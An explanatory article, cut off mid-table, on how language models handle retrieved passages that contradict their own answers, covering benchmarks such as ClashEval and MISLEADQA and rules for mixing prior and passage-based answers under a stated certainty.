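# Context-certainty obedience: how language models weigh a doubtful retrieved passage against their own answer

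## What happens when a retrieved passage contradicts what a model already believes?

Context-certainty obedience is the degree to which a language model's answer follows the certainty attached to a passage in its prompt. Shayegh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) coined the term in *Can LLMs Take Retrieved Information with a Grain of Salt?* and measured this obedience in eight models. Language models often read retrieved text before they answer, as when a chatbot searches the web or a company's assistant searches the company's files. Sometimes that text disagrees with the answer the model would have given without it.

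In some of these cases, the model should accept the passage. Rashtchian and Juan give an example in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (2025): the number of food allergens that require labelling in the United States rose to nine when sesame was added in 2023. A model trained on older text will tend to answer eight, and a current page can correct it. In other cases, the model should not trust the page at all. Shortly after Google released AI Overviews, in which its Gemini model summarises search results, the feature recommended that people add glue to their pizza and eat rocks. According to *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, this advice apparently came from joke posts on Reddit and articles in the satirical paper The Onion, which Gemini treated as serious.

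### How retrieval-augmented question answering works

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes probabilities for what comes next, using billions of numbers, called weights, that were set by training on a very large body of text. On its own, a model answers only from these weights. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives it relevant documents to read first. Hagen, Mothe and colleagues divide RAG into a retrieval phase, in which a search system finds the documents, and a generation phase, in which the model composes an answer from them.

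The user's question first goes to a retriever, the search component. Older retrievers look for passages that share words with the question. Newer ones convert the question and every passage into lists of numbers and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The surrounding software then pastes the few highest-ranked passages into the prompt, the text that the model reads, along with the question and usually an instruction to use the passages. The model writes its answer as a continuation of that prompt.

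The model now has to judge which sources are doubtful, a job that used to belong to the person searching. *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes retrieval as having turned from a destination into an input channel, with nobody scanning the list of links and skipping the dubious ones. Fragments also reach the model without their surrounding text, so a sentence may have lost the date or condition that limited it.

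The other is that retrievers rank passages by relevance, and a relevant passage can be false. Rashtchian and Juan argue that it may not even be useful. They ask whether a passage is "sufficient", meaning that it contains everything needed for a definitive answer. One of their examples is a question about the laboratory whose room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error is would be relevant, but to be sufficient it would also have to name CERN. Sufficiency is a better test than relevance, but a false passage can still pass it, because a passage that clearly names the wrong laboratory also contains a definitive answer.

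### What it means for a model to hold an answer

Suppose someone asks a model what year a certain bridge opened. With no passage in the prompt, the model answers year A. The retriever then finds a passage that gives year B.

A model "holds" year A for the bridge in the sense that it tends to produce year A when someone asks. The weights contain no entry for the bridge that an engineer could look up. Year A is the model's prior answer, and researchers obtain it by leaving the passage out. *ClashEval* (2024), the data set that Shayegh and colleagues used, compares the model's answer without a document to its answer with one. In some of the documents, the fact in question has been altered.

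A single reply shows only one of the answers a model might give, so researchers usually want to know how likely each answer is. One way to find out is to use token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose year A is 1931 and the model splits it into "19" and "31". The probability of the whole answer is the probability of "19" multiplied by the probability of "31" given that "19" is already there. If both are 0.9, the answer has a probability of about 0.8.

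The alternative is repeated sampling. The experimenter asks the same question a hundred times, with random word choice switched on, and counts how often each answer appears. For example, year A might come up in 80 replies, year B in 10 and a third year in the remaining 10. Sampling takes more computation, but it works on commercial models whose providers do not disclose token probabilities. It also suits models that reason at length before they answer, because the probability of the last few tokens depends heavily on the preceding reasoning.

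Counting requires a decision about which replies are the same. "1931" and "It opened in 1931" are different strings and one answer. A measure called semantic entropy deals with this by first grouping the replies by meaning and then computing how spread out the groups are:

$$H = -\sum_m p(m)\,\log_2 p(m)$$

$p(m)$ is the share of replies with meaning $m$. $H$ is zero if all hundred replies have the same meaning, about 0.92 bits for the 80–10–10 split, and about 1.58 bits for an even split between three years.

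One can also ask the model how sure it is. *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* (2024) did this with two differently worded prompts and used the replies to sort the questions into four levels of confidence. The lowest level contained the questions on which the model expressed doubt both times. Stated confidence is a different measure from the spread of a model's answers, and the two may disagree.

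*Certainty robustness* (2026) warns against the word "belief", arguing that models continue a text according to learned patterns and keep no conscious state of belief about their answers. Here, "what the model believes" can still be shorthand for the answer it gives without a retrieved passage, which can be measured.

Measurements of what a model already believes are less stable than that phrase suggests, however. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents cases in which a model knows the right answer but still gives a wrong one, with high answer probability and low semantic entropy. The effect appeared under more than one prompt wording, including one presented as coming from someone working on a major school project. A prior answer is therefore always the answer to a particular prompt, and careful experimenters keep the wording fixed when they add the passage.

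Retrieved passages can also keep a model from giving an answer it knows, even when they offer no competing answer. Dai and colleagues put 500 questions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023. Without passages, 23.6% of its answers matched the reference answer exactly. With a prompt full of retrieved passages that did not support the answer, the figure fell to 8.0%. Rashtchian and Juan report something similar for Gemma, a family of open models from Google. It answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passage and 66.1% wrongly with passages that had too little information to answer the question. They suggest that extra text seems to raise a model's confidence, so that it guesses where it might otherwise have said it did not know. Both models are old, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect today.

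### When the passage offers a rival answer

The context-based answer, the counterpart of the prior answer, is the one the model gives when it treats the passage as true. Researchers can elicit it with the same tools, by putting the passage in the prompt with a statement that it is reliable. In the bridge case they would expect nearly all the replies to give year B, but they need to check. A long passage may mention the years when the bridge was designed, begun and opened, and the model may pick the wrong one. It may also still give year A.

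A knowledge conflict occurs when the passage supports a different answer from the prior answer. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) defines it as a contradiction between the information in the context and the model's "parametric memory", the usual term for what the weights hold. The degree of conflict depends on how certain the model is. *When Do LLMs Listen?* distinguishes high certainty, where the model strongly prefers one answer, from moderate certainty, where several answers are about equally likely, and low certainty, where probability is spread too thinly to show a preference. If 80 of the model's 100 replies about the bridge give year A, a passage that gives year B creates a real conflict, but if the replies scatter over twenty different years, the same passage supplies a missing answer and contradicts very little.

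The right answer also depends on what the question asks for. If it asks what year the passage says the bridge opened, the answer is year B, even if the passage is wrong. If it asks when the bridge opened, the passage is only evidence. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) point out in *Task Matters* that earlier studies largely assumed the model should rely on the passage.

### The bridge question in three prompts

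The first prompt contains only the question. A sensible reader in the model's position would answer year A and, being only about 80% sure, might add that the answer is from memory.

The second prompt puts the passage first and gives no source for it. People who half remember a date and then read a different one in an ordinary reference text usually switch, and they are usually right to, since the writer has probably checked. But someone who attended the opening would not switch. How far a model should move toward the passage's answer depends on how trustworthy such passages generally are, and the prompt doesn't include that information.

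The third prompt has the same passage and a note that it is only 30% certain to be reliable. The passage is therefore more likely than not to be worthless, in which case the reader has to rely on memory. Year A is still the best single answer, but year B is now more likely than it was before, and a reader who had room to explain would mention it. How much more likely depends on the formula for mixing the two answers.

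Over-deference means moving further towards the passage than its certainty warrants. In the clearest case, a model would give year B in 95 of 100 replies to both the second and third prompts, as if the note were not there. In a milder case, the count would drop to 60 on the third prompt. The note would then have some effect, but the model would still usually choose year B because of a passage that is probably unreliable. Single replies can hide these patterns, because one reply of "year A" to the third prompt could come just as easily from a model that ignored the passage altogether as from one that weighed the note correctly.

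In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) use the term "context-compliance regime" for cases where retrieved text dominates the final answer despite a conflict with the model's own knowledge. They stress that accuracy alone does not reveal how the model used the text. If most passages in a test are correct, a model that copies every one of them will score well.

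The bridge example is simple, with one passage, one disputed fact and a number attached. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that purpose-built misleading passages differ from what real retrievers return, which mostly comes from credible collections. That objection is fair when the aim is to estimate how often models go wrong in use. It is weaker against experiments on how a model weighs a passage, because the experimenter has to control what the passage claims and how reliable it is supposed to be.

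### Obedience to the certainty, not to the passage

Shayegh and colleagues use "obedience" to mean following the certainty stated for a passage, so an obedient model usually does not repeat the claim in a passage marked as doubtful. A model whose own answer is year A has low obedience if it copies year B from a passage marked as 30% certain. If the same passage is marked as 95% certain, an obedient model answers year B in most replies, and a model that insists on year A is disobedient.

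It would be disobedient even if the bridge did open in year A, because obedience concerns how the answer relates to the note, and a wrong note can lead an obedient model to a wrong answer. A model that distrusts everything it reads isn't obedient either. Suppose it gives year B in 10 replies out of 100 without any passage, and still in 10 out of 100 when it sees the passage with the 30% note. It would then be treating the passage as uninformative, which is not what the note means.

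### The certainty a model is told and its own doubt

In the third prompt, the doubt about the passage comes from outside the model. The number might come from a system that scores websites, or from records of who published a text and when, which Dai and colleagues recommend storing alongside the documents. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to teach models to take a passage's credibility into account as they write. All such work gives the model a judgment of credibility and tests how the model uses it.

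Even without the note, a passage can give reason for doubt, as it would if it said the bridge opened two years before construction began. An attentive reader would distrust that date without prompting, but researchers have to look indirectly for signs that a model does. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) had models answer the same questions with no context, correct context and misleading context, then compared their answers and confidence. Correct context raised accuracy, while misleading context could lead to wrong answers given with high confidence. *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts* measured uncertainty using the model's logits, the raw scores behind its token probabilities, and found the same pattern, with misleading text often producing answers that were both wrong and confident.

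That result needs careful reading, because a model's uncertainty about its answer is not quite the same as its uncertainty about the passage. A model that is nearly certain of year B after reading the passage may be certain of little more than that the passage contains year B. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, also tested models from four families, with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, and found that they detected conflicting evidence and represented the warning signs internally, but did not change their recommendations accordingly. This finding is in tension with the stronger claim in *Certainty robustness* that current models have no internal model of certainty or truth. At least in these models, there seems to be an internal signal that tracks problems, but it has too little influence on the answer.

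Experiments on how a model responds to a stated certainty do not show how it responds to a passage's own plausibility, or the reverse. A model might follow every certainty note but accept any false passage that comes without one. Another might notice an impossible construction date but ignore a note that says "30% certain". The two kinds of certainty can also conflict within a single prompt. For example, a note might rate a passage 90% certain when the passage has the bridge opening before construction began. A model that follows the note will give the passage's answer, year B, and count as obedient. A model that relies on its own reading will keep its original answer, year A, and count as disobedient, even though it has the better reasons.

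## How often does a model give up a correct answer for a wrong passage?

In tests from 2024 to 2026, language models gave up a correct answer for a single false passage in 31% to 85% of cases. Claude Opus had the lowest rate, in 2024, and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had the highest, in October 2026. The difference doesn't mean models are getting worse, since the later test used fairly small open models and quite different questions.

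These figures come from experiments with the second bridge prompt, which has no note about the passage's reliability. Here the experimenter knows that year A is correct and counts how often the model switches to year B.

### Passages altered by degrees

In 2024, three Stanford researchers built *ClashEval*, a set of 1,294 questions in six domains: drug dosages, Olympic records, recent news, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote each question from a real web page, and an excerpt from that page served as the passage. The researchers then altered the answer in the excerpt. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by each of ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century in either direction. They altered each name and place in three ways. Bob Green, for example, might become Rob Greene (slight), Bilgorn Grevalle (significant) or Blob Lawnface (comical).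 This produced nearly 10,000 altered passages.

One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The source page gave 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the page and 30 mg with it. When the researchers changed the dose on the page, GPT-4o answered 45 mg if the page gave 45 mg, but 20 mg if it gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

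The researchers distinguished context bias, the tendency to take a wrong answer from the passage when the model's own answer was right, from prior bias, the tendency to keep a wrong answer when the passage is right. The 45 mg olanzapine page counts towards neither, because the passage's answer and the model's were both wrong. A test needs to measure both biases, because a model that ignored every passage would have no context bias and would look perfect in an experiment with only false passages.

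The table covers cases where the model's own answer was right and the passage's was wrong. The last column gives the context-following rate, which is the share of replies that matched the passage's answer, leaving out replies that matched neither answer.

| Model | Kept its correct answer | Took the passage's wrong answer | Gave neither | Context-following rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 35% |
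| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 73% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 72% |

Llama-3 gave the passage's wrong answer less often than GPT-4o did, but only because more than a quarter of its replies matched neither the correct answer nor the passage's. When its reply did match one of the two, it chose the passage's answer more often than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o's place in the table is surprising, because it led a popular ranking of chatbots in June 2024 but did worse here than the smaller Claude Sonnet.

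The six models showed prior bias much less often than they wrongly followed the passage. When only the passage was right, they took its answer in 79% to 90% of cases and kept their own wrong answer in 4% to 7%.

Part of that lean toward the passage came from the prompt. The researchers copied its wording, "Use the following pieces of retrieved context to answer the question," from popular open-source retrieval software. A model that answers from the passage is following this instruction, so "bias" is slightly harsh. The researchers also tested GPT-4 with a strict prompt that ruled out prior knowledge and a loose one that invited it to use reasonable judgment. With the loose prompt, GPT-4 followed the passage less often, and its own confidence mattered more.

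All six models are now more than two years old, so the percentages are best treated as historical, but two patterns behind them have held up better.

### Absurd values and confident answers

Models adopted an altered value less often the further it was from the true one. The models that scored best overall started from a lower rate, and their rate fell faster as the alterations grew. At the same degree of alteration, Claude Opus took the wrong value 30% less often than GPT-4o. The tendency to reject distant values gives some protection against nonsense, but it protects least against the errors that are hardest to spot. An out-of-date dose or population figure usually differs from the current one by a modest amount, so a model that rejects an altered dose of 300 mg may well accept one of 45 mg.

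The models were also less likely to follow the passage when they had been more confident in their answer without it. For models with available token probabilities, the researchers measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in that prior answer, then fitted a straight line for each domain. The slopes ran from −0.1 to −0.45, so going from no confidence to complete confidence lowered the chance of following the passage by only 10 to 45 percentage points. A model could therefore give up a correct answer even when it was nearly sure of it.

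Adding four more related documents to the prompt lowered GPT-4o's rate of taking the wrong answer from 58% to 38%, and Claude Opus's from 29% to 24%. But Claude Opus also became worse at accepting corrections. When the passage was right and the model's own answer was wrong, it took the passage's answer in 78% of cases, down from 90%.

### Choosing the more probable answer

The link with confidence led to a proposed fix. The model answers twice, once without the passage and once with it, and the software compares the average token probabilities of the two answers. It returns the answer from memory if that answer has the higher average probability, and otherwise returns the answer given with the passage.

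The raw comparison is flawed because probabilities bunch near the top of the scale when the model has a passage to copy from, but spread almost evenly when it answers from memory. Suppose a model gives 1931 for the bridge from memory with an average token probability of 0.9, and year B from the passage with 0.97. The raw comparison favors year B. But 0.9 may be higher than 80% of the probabilities for answers from memory, while 0.97 may be higher than only 40% of those for answers with a passage. The researchers therefore compared these percentiles, which favors 1931 in this example.

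For GPT-4o, accuracy over all the conflict cases rose from 61.5% to 69.3% with the raw rule and to 75.4% with percentiles. With percentiles, GPT-4o gave the passage's wrong answer in about 21% of the cases where only its own answer was right, down from 61%. But it wrongly kept its own answer in about 17% of the cases where only the passage was right, up from 4%. (In its results for this method, *ClashEval* gives each of these shares at half the size, because it divides by all the conflict cases instead of just the relevant kind.) When the researchers reverted to the memory answer at random, often enough to wrongly keep it at the same rate, accuracy was only 57.5%, so the gain didn't come simply from using memory more often.

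The tradeoff was worse for Llama-3. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, but the share of relevant cases in which it wrongly kept its own answer rose from 4% to about 38%. The method also needs token probabilities, which some providers withhold. It compares only how probable the two answers are, so it treats a passage from a medical reference work the same as one from an anonymous forum.

### Misleading passages that people actually wrote

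An altered page is simpler than most misinformation because it is an accurate document with one wrong figure, and nobody wrote it to persuade. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) introduced RAGuard, a fact-checking data set that uses a messier source, Reddit discussions. The model has to judge real claims in a field such as politics, where people frame evidence selectively, with the discussions a retriever finds. The data set labels each discussion as supporting, misleading or unrelated.

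Every retrieval system in the test did worse than the same model with no retrieval, the "zero-shot" baseline of the title. Human annotators consistently did better, so a reader with ordinary caution about Reddit could judge the material.

This compares total accuracy, so it doesn't show how often a model switched answers. Retrieval can make a model lose some correct answers and gain others, and a total below the baseline means that the losses outnumbered the gains. On *ClashEval*, unaltered pages instead raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 47% to 94%, so whether retrieval helps or harms depends a great deal on the collection. The misleading posts in RAGuard are natural, which answers the complaint that experimenters invent their passages. But the collection is unusual, since few companies would have a fact-checking system retrieve only from Reddit.

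### True passages about the wrong thing

A passage can also mislead without containing anything false. In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) used 959 multiple-choice questions to compare such passages with plainly false ones.

One example asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on January 1, 1997, which was $4.25 an hour, and comes with three possible passages. The correct passage gives $4.25, and the false one gives $5.15 for the same date. The out-of-scope passage gives $5.15 for January 1, 1998, which is true but for the wrong year. In other questions, the out-of-scope passage is about a different place or thing. Ohio has an Adams Township in Clinton County and another in Coshocton County, and an out-of-scope passage gives the population of the wrong one.

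Each question has five options: the right answer, the wrong answer that both misleading passages support, two other wrong answers and "Insufficient information". Each model answered every question under eight conditions: with no passage, with each of the three passages alone, and with the correct passage paired with each misleading one, in both orders. The prompt didn't say how to use the passages, so models were under less pressure to follow them than in the Stanford test.

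Wang and colleagues tested six open models from four families, with 8 to 32 billion weights, and switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it. On average, the models answered 48% of the questions correctly with no passage. The table shows what happened to those correct answers, except in the row for the correct passage alone, which covers all 959 questions.

| Passages in the prompt | Right answer | Wrong answer from the misleading passage | "Insufficient information" |
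|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alone | 98.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| False alone | 17.9% | 75.4% | 6.4% |
| Out-of-scope alone | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% |
| Correct, then false | 95.2% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| False, then correct | 58.9% | 38.1% | 2.7% |
| Correct and out-of-scope, average of both orders | 98.8% | 0.9% | under 0.1% |

When given a false passage on its own, models gave up a correct answer three times out of four. Within the Qwen family, the rate rose from 64% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, although each model's rate covers only the questions it had answered correctly without a passage.

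One outlier, OLMo-2 with 13 billion weights, raised the average for out-of-scope passages. It took the wrong answer 73% of the time, while the other five models averaged 21%. In a separate task, Wang and colleagues asked the models whether an out-of-scope passage applied to the question, and the models correctly said no in 62% of cases. Even on questions where a model had recognised the mismatch, it chose the passage's answer 20% of the time when it saw only that passage. Yu and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting a problem and acting on it. In Wang and colleagues' study, however, the judgment and the answer came from separate requests, so a model may not have noticed the mismatch while answering.

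The models were also given pairs of conflicting passages, such as one that gives $4.25 and another that gives $5.15 for the same date, when their answer without passages was $4.25. They nearly always kept the correct answer when the correct passage came first, but they went wrong in 38% of cases when the false passage came first. Qwen3-14B's error rate rose from 0.4% to 52%. The two prompts contain the same evidence, and the model's answer without passages is the same, so the difference has to come from position. Wang and colleagues placed the passages after the question, so the first passage was also the closest to it, and their experiment can't tell which of the two mattered. Either way, the result matters for retrieval systems that list passages by rank, because a false passage at the top may keep its influence even when a correct one follows.

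### Answers that were partly guesses

Some of the correct answers that the models gave up were probably guesses. A model that guesses among four substantive options will be right a quarter of the time, and the experiment counts those correct guesses as things the model knew.

To screen out lucky guesses, Wang and colleagues rearranged the answer options on 200 questions. Only 62% of the answers that were correct in the original order were correct in all three orders. On those questions, the model followed the false passage 55% of the time, compared with 71% before the stricter selection.

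Models also followed the false passage more often on some kinds of question than others, more than 98% of the time on the minimum-wage questions but 37% of the time on general questions whose answer depends on a location. One plausible reason is that few models are confident about facts such as Nebraska's minimum wage in 1997, which would fit the Stanford finding about confidence. But the two sets of questions also differ in wording and source.

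### Telling the model to stick to the passages

Companies that build retrieval systems often tell the model to answer only from the documents. Wang and colleagues tried a careful version of this instruction, which told the model to use only evidence about the exact entity, time and conditions in the question, and not to correct that evidence from outside knowledge. If the evidence was missing or contradictory, the model had to choose "Insufficient information".

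When the only passage was out of scope, misled answers fell from 29% to 15%, but right answers also fell, from 57% to 7%, and abstentions rose from 12% to 78%. The instruction required the models to abstain here, since they had no applicable evidence. A user who wanted to know the wage in 1997 would still have been better served by an answer from the models' memory.

When the models received both the correct and the false passage, they picked the false answer 13% of the time instead of 21%. Right answers dropped from 77% to 42%. Abstentions, which the instruction again called for, rose from 2% to 44%. Abstention rates ranged from 7% for the largest Qwen model to 99% for Gemma.

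The instruction can't help when the false passage is the only one in the prompt. The passage is about the right place and date, so a model that follows the instruction perfectly will repeat the error. The models gave the false answer 69% of the time, slightly less than the 75% without any instruction. The instruction also lowered accuracy when the prompt contained only the correct passage, from 99% to 91%, mostly because the two smaller Qwen models began to choose wrong options.

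An instruction like this replaces one extreme with another. It stops the model from checking the passage against its memory, which was the only way to tell that the passage was false in these prompts.

### Stronger models and more plausible documents

The six open models were small and answered without reasoning first, so the problem might be smaller in better systems. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five stronger models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and a Gemini model. To guard against lucky guesses, it used only questions that all five models repeatedly answered correctly without a document.

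Part of the test used professional-level questions in psychology, economics and health, with encyclopedia-style articles that a language model wrote to support the most tempting wrong option. The test also used two older collections of conflicting passages, ConflictQA and FaithEval. Taken together, the five models adopted the document's answer in most cases on every set except FaithEval, whose passages make openly counterfactual claims. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers most often, and Gemini behaved more like the open models.

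The altered doses and comical names produced the same pattern in 2024. Models resist plainly absurd claims but give way to ones that a knowledgeable person might believe. The psychology articles misled the models most, and replies based on those articles mentioned the conflict least often. Across all the sets, only about a third of the replies mentioned it. Those replies were much more likely to keep the correct answer, though the Gemini and Qwen models sometimes pointed out the conflict and still adopted the wrong answer.

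### When a switch is a reasonable bet

All these rates cover only questions where the model's own answer was right and the passage was wrong, so every switch is an error. The model doesn't know which questions those are when it answers. GPT-4o answered 47% of the Stanford questions correctly from memory and 94% with an accurate page. If nine in ten pages in a collection were accurate, a model with those scores that followed every page would get about 85% of the questions right, compared with 47% from memory, but it would still do terribly on a test that used only the inaccurate pages.

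Whether a switching rate of 61% is too high or too low therefore depends on how reliable the passages are, and the prompts in these experiments gave no figure for that.

Counting switches also reduces a gradual change to a yes or a no. Wang and colleagues recorded the option with the highest probability, so a false passage that cuts the probability of the right answer from 95% to 55% doesn't count as causing a switch, while one that cuts it from 52% to 45% does if the wrong answer moves ahead. A model that moved part of the way towards a doubtful passage, as a sensible reader would, could be counted either way. Judging the size of the move requires a stated certainty for the passage, which Shayegh and colleagues later added to the *ClashEval* questions, and a rule for how far that certainty should shift the answer.

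## How far should an answer move towards a passage that may be wrong?

A model that reads a passage marked as 30% certain should move about 30% of the way from its prior answer to its context-based answer. This rule is a weighted average of two sets of probabilities, and Shayegh and colleagues measure obedience against a mixture of this kind. The average is easy to calculate, but deciding what "30% certain" means is harder, because several sensible readings lead to different answers.

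### A hundred passages with the same note

In the bridge example, the prior answer is 0.80 for year A, 0.10 for year B and 0.10 for other years. Suppose the context-based answer is 0.0001 for year A, 0.9899 for year B and 0.01 for other years, which allows for an occasional misreading.

In a hundred cases like this one, each with a passage marked as 30% certain, 30 of the passages are reliable and 70 are worthless if the notes are accurate. In the 30 reliable cases, a sensible reader follows the passage and nearly always answers year B. In the other 70, the reader has only memory, which gives year A 56 times, year B 7 times and some other year 7 times. Altogether, the reader answers year A about 56 times, year B 37 times and other years 7 times.

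The law of total probability expresses the same reasoning as a formula. Let $R$ stand for "the passage is reliable" and let $w$ be the probability of $R$. For any answer $a$,

$$P(a) = w\,P(a \mid R) + (1-w)\,P(a \mid \text{not } R)$$

where the vertical bar means "given that". The context-based answer supplies $P(a \mid R)$. The prior answer supplies $P(a \mid \text{not } R)$, provided that an unreliable passage tells the reader nothing at all. With these substitutions, the formula becomes the interpolation target:

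$$\text{target}(a) = w \cdot \text{context}(a) + (1-w) \cdot \text{prior}(a)$$

For year A this is 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.7 × 0.80, or about 0.56. For year B it is 0.3 × 0.9899 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 0.37. Year A should still be the more likely answer, but year B is now nearly four times as probable as it was from memory. A model that gave year B in 60 of 100 replies would overshoot the target of 37 by 23 replies, and one that stayed at 10 would undershoot it by 27.

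The target changes linearly with certainty, from the prior answer at 0% to the context-based answer at 100%. Each extra percentage point of certainty lowers the target for year A by 0.8 points and raises the target for year B by about 0.9.

### Learning from a cloudy sky

Philosophers know this formula as Jeffrey's rule, after Richard Jeffrey, who proposed it in 1965 for evidence that falls short of certainty. The standard Bayesian rule, conditionalization, requires people to become certain of whatever they learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* retells Jeffrey's example of a gambler for whom that is too much. She knows that a horse called Mudrunner does exceptionally well on muddy courses. She looks up at a very cloudy sky and becomes more confident that the course will be muddy, but not certain. Her new probability that Mudrunner wins is

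$$P(\text{win} \mid \text{muddy})\,P_{\text{new}}(\text{muddy}) + P(\text{win} \mid \text{not muddy})\,P_{\text{new}}(\text{not muddy})$$

The clouds change how likely mud is but not how well Mudrunner runs in it, so the two conditional probabilities stay the same. Replacing "muddy" with "the passage is reliable" and "win" with "the bridge opened in year A" gives the interpolation target.

The rule is valid only if the conditional probabilities stay fixed. *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (2013) gives this as the assumption behind the rule, and Munk, Mead and Wood (2022) make it a formal requirement in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*. In the bridge case, the note may change how likely the passage is to be reliable, but not what the model should answer if the passage is reliable, or if it isn't. A bare "30% certain" meets this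 condition. Adding "because this site often gives the year construction ended" violates it, because even if the passage is wrong, the reader has now learned that the bridge probably opened in year B or soon after, so the plain prior no longer describes the unreliable case.

Jonathan Weisberg raised a deeper objection to Jeffrey's rule in 2009, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out. Suppose someone sees a jelly bean that looks red and becomes more confident that it is red. If she then learns that the lighting is tricky, her confidence should fall. But learning about the lighting before she looked would have given her no information about the bean's colour. Jeffrey's rule can't produce both results, because it keeps lighting and colour unrelated, as they were before she looked.

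Other statements in the prompt can also undermine a certainty note. Suppose a later line warns that the scoring system was faulty that week. The warning is relevant to the bridge only because it gives a reason to distrust the note's 30% rating. The formula has no term for the quality of the rating, so someone has to revise $w$ before applying the formula. This limits the target more in long prompts, where one statement can undermine another, than in a test with a single passage and note.

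### Why average and not multiply?

The target also belongs to a family of rules for combining several people's opinions. One such rule is linear pooling, which takes a weighted average of their probabilities. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace it to Stone in 1961 or even to Laplace. If three climate experts put the probability of a certain rise in temperature at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, equal weights give 0.5. In the bridge case, the two "experts" are the model answering from memory and the same model answering as though the passage were true.

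The main rival is geometric pooling, which multiplies the probabilities after raising each to the power of its weight:

$$\text{geometric}(a) = c \cdot \text{prior}(a)^{1-w} \cdot \text{context}(a)^{w}$$

The constant $c$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With a certainty of 30%, the two rules rank different years first.

| | Year A | Year B | Other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior answer | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
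| Context-based answer | 0.0001 | 0.9899 | 0.01 |
| Linear mixture | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Geometric mixture | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.17 |

The geometric mixture ranks year B first, even though the passage is probably worthless, because the context-based answer gives year A a probability of only 0.0001, and a factor that close to zero sharply lowers a product. If that probability were 0.01, with year B at 0.98, year A would win by 0.46 to 0.43. The linear result for year A would rise by only 0.003. It is worrying for the winner to depend on the difference between 0.01 and 0.0001, because a hundred sampled replies could easily fail to distinguish them. If the probability were exactly zero, any certainty above 0% would rule year A out, so Dietrich and List allow geometric pooling only for probabilities above zero.

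Each rule has a mathematical property in its favor. When there are more than two possible answers, linear pooling is the only method that meets two conditions: if everyone has the same probabilities, the group has them too, and the group's probability for an event depends only on the individual probabilities for that event. For the bridge, the second condition means that the target for year B stays the same however the remaining probability is divided between year A and the other years.

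Geometric pooling has the advantage of giving the same result whether new information arrives before or after the pooling. Linear pooling with fixed weights lacks this property. Suppose a photograph turns up that is four times as likely to exist if the bridge opened in year B as if it opened in any other year. Updating the linear mixture raises the probability of year B from 0.37 to 0.70. Updating the prior and context-based answers separately, then mixing them with the same 30% weight as before, gives only 0.51.

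Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be defended as a fair procedure, but not as the best use of the evidence. That conclusion doesn't carry over to a passage with a stated certainty. In their setting, a weight measures an expert's competence and stays fixed, whereas here $w$ is the probability that the passage is reliable. The photograph supports the passage's claim, so it also raises $w$ from 0.30 to 0.57. Mixing the two updated answers with this new weight gives 0.70 again, so the order of mixing and updating doesn't matter when the weight can change too.

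The geometric rule makes more sense for combining the opinions of two people who have studied the same evidence and interpret it differently. If one of them thinks an answer is nearly impossible, a group might reasonably give that opinion great weight. The context-based answer, by contrast, describes what follows if the passage is true, so its near-zero probability for year A should have no influence on the cases where the passage is worthless. Decoding methods that combine the logarithms of a model's two outputs can have the same problem, because a near-zero probability in one output can rule out an answer that the other supports.

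Dietrich and List also discuss a third method, multiplicative pooling, for people with separate private information. It multiplies their probabilities instead of averaging them, because if several experts each reach 0.9 from independent evidence, the group should be more than 90% sure. In the bridge example, it would give year B a probability of about 0.99. The method has no weight for a doubtful source, so the 30% would not affect the result.

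### What "30% certain" can mean

*The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) shows how much can depend on how one percentage is interpreted. In its example, a disease affects 1% of people, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. The problem is to find the chance of disease when someone sees the result in the dark and is 80% certain that it is positive.

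A definite positive test would make the probability about 15%, and a definite negative about 0.1%. Jeffrey's rule weights these 80 to 20, which gives 12%. A method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl gives 3%, because it treats the 80% as the strength of a clue. It assumes that what the person saw is four times as likely with a positive test as with a negative one. Only about 6% of tests are positive, so even after that clue the test is more likely to be negative.

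On Jeffrey's reading, the figure is a final judgement of the test, "all things considered", while on Pearl's it is one piece of evidence judged on its own, with "nothing else considered". Both phrases appear in the literature, and Jacobs admits that it is often unclear when to use which method.

A certainty note is at least as ambiguous. The table shows what happens to the bridge question under five readings of "30% certain".

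| Meaning of the figure | Year A | Year B | Other years |
|---|---|---|---|
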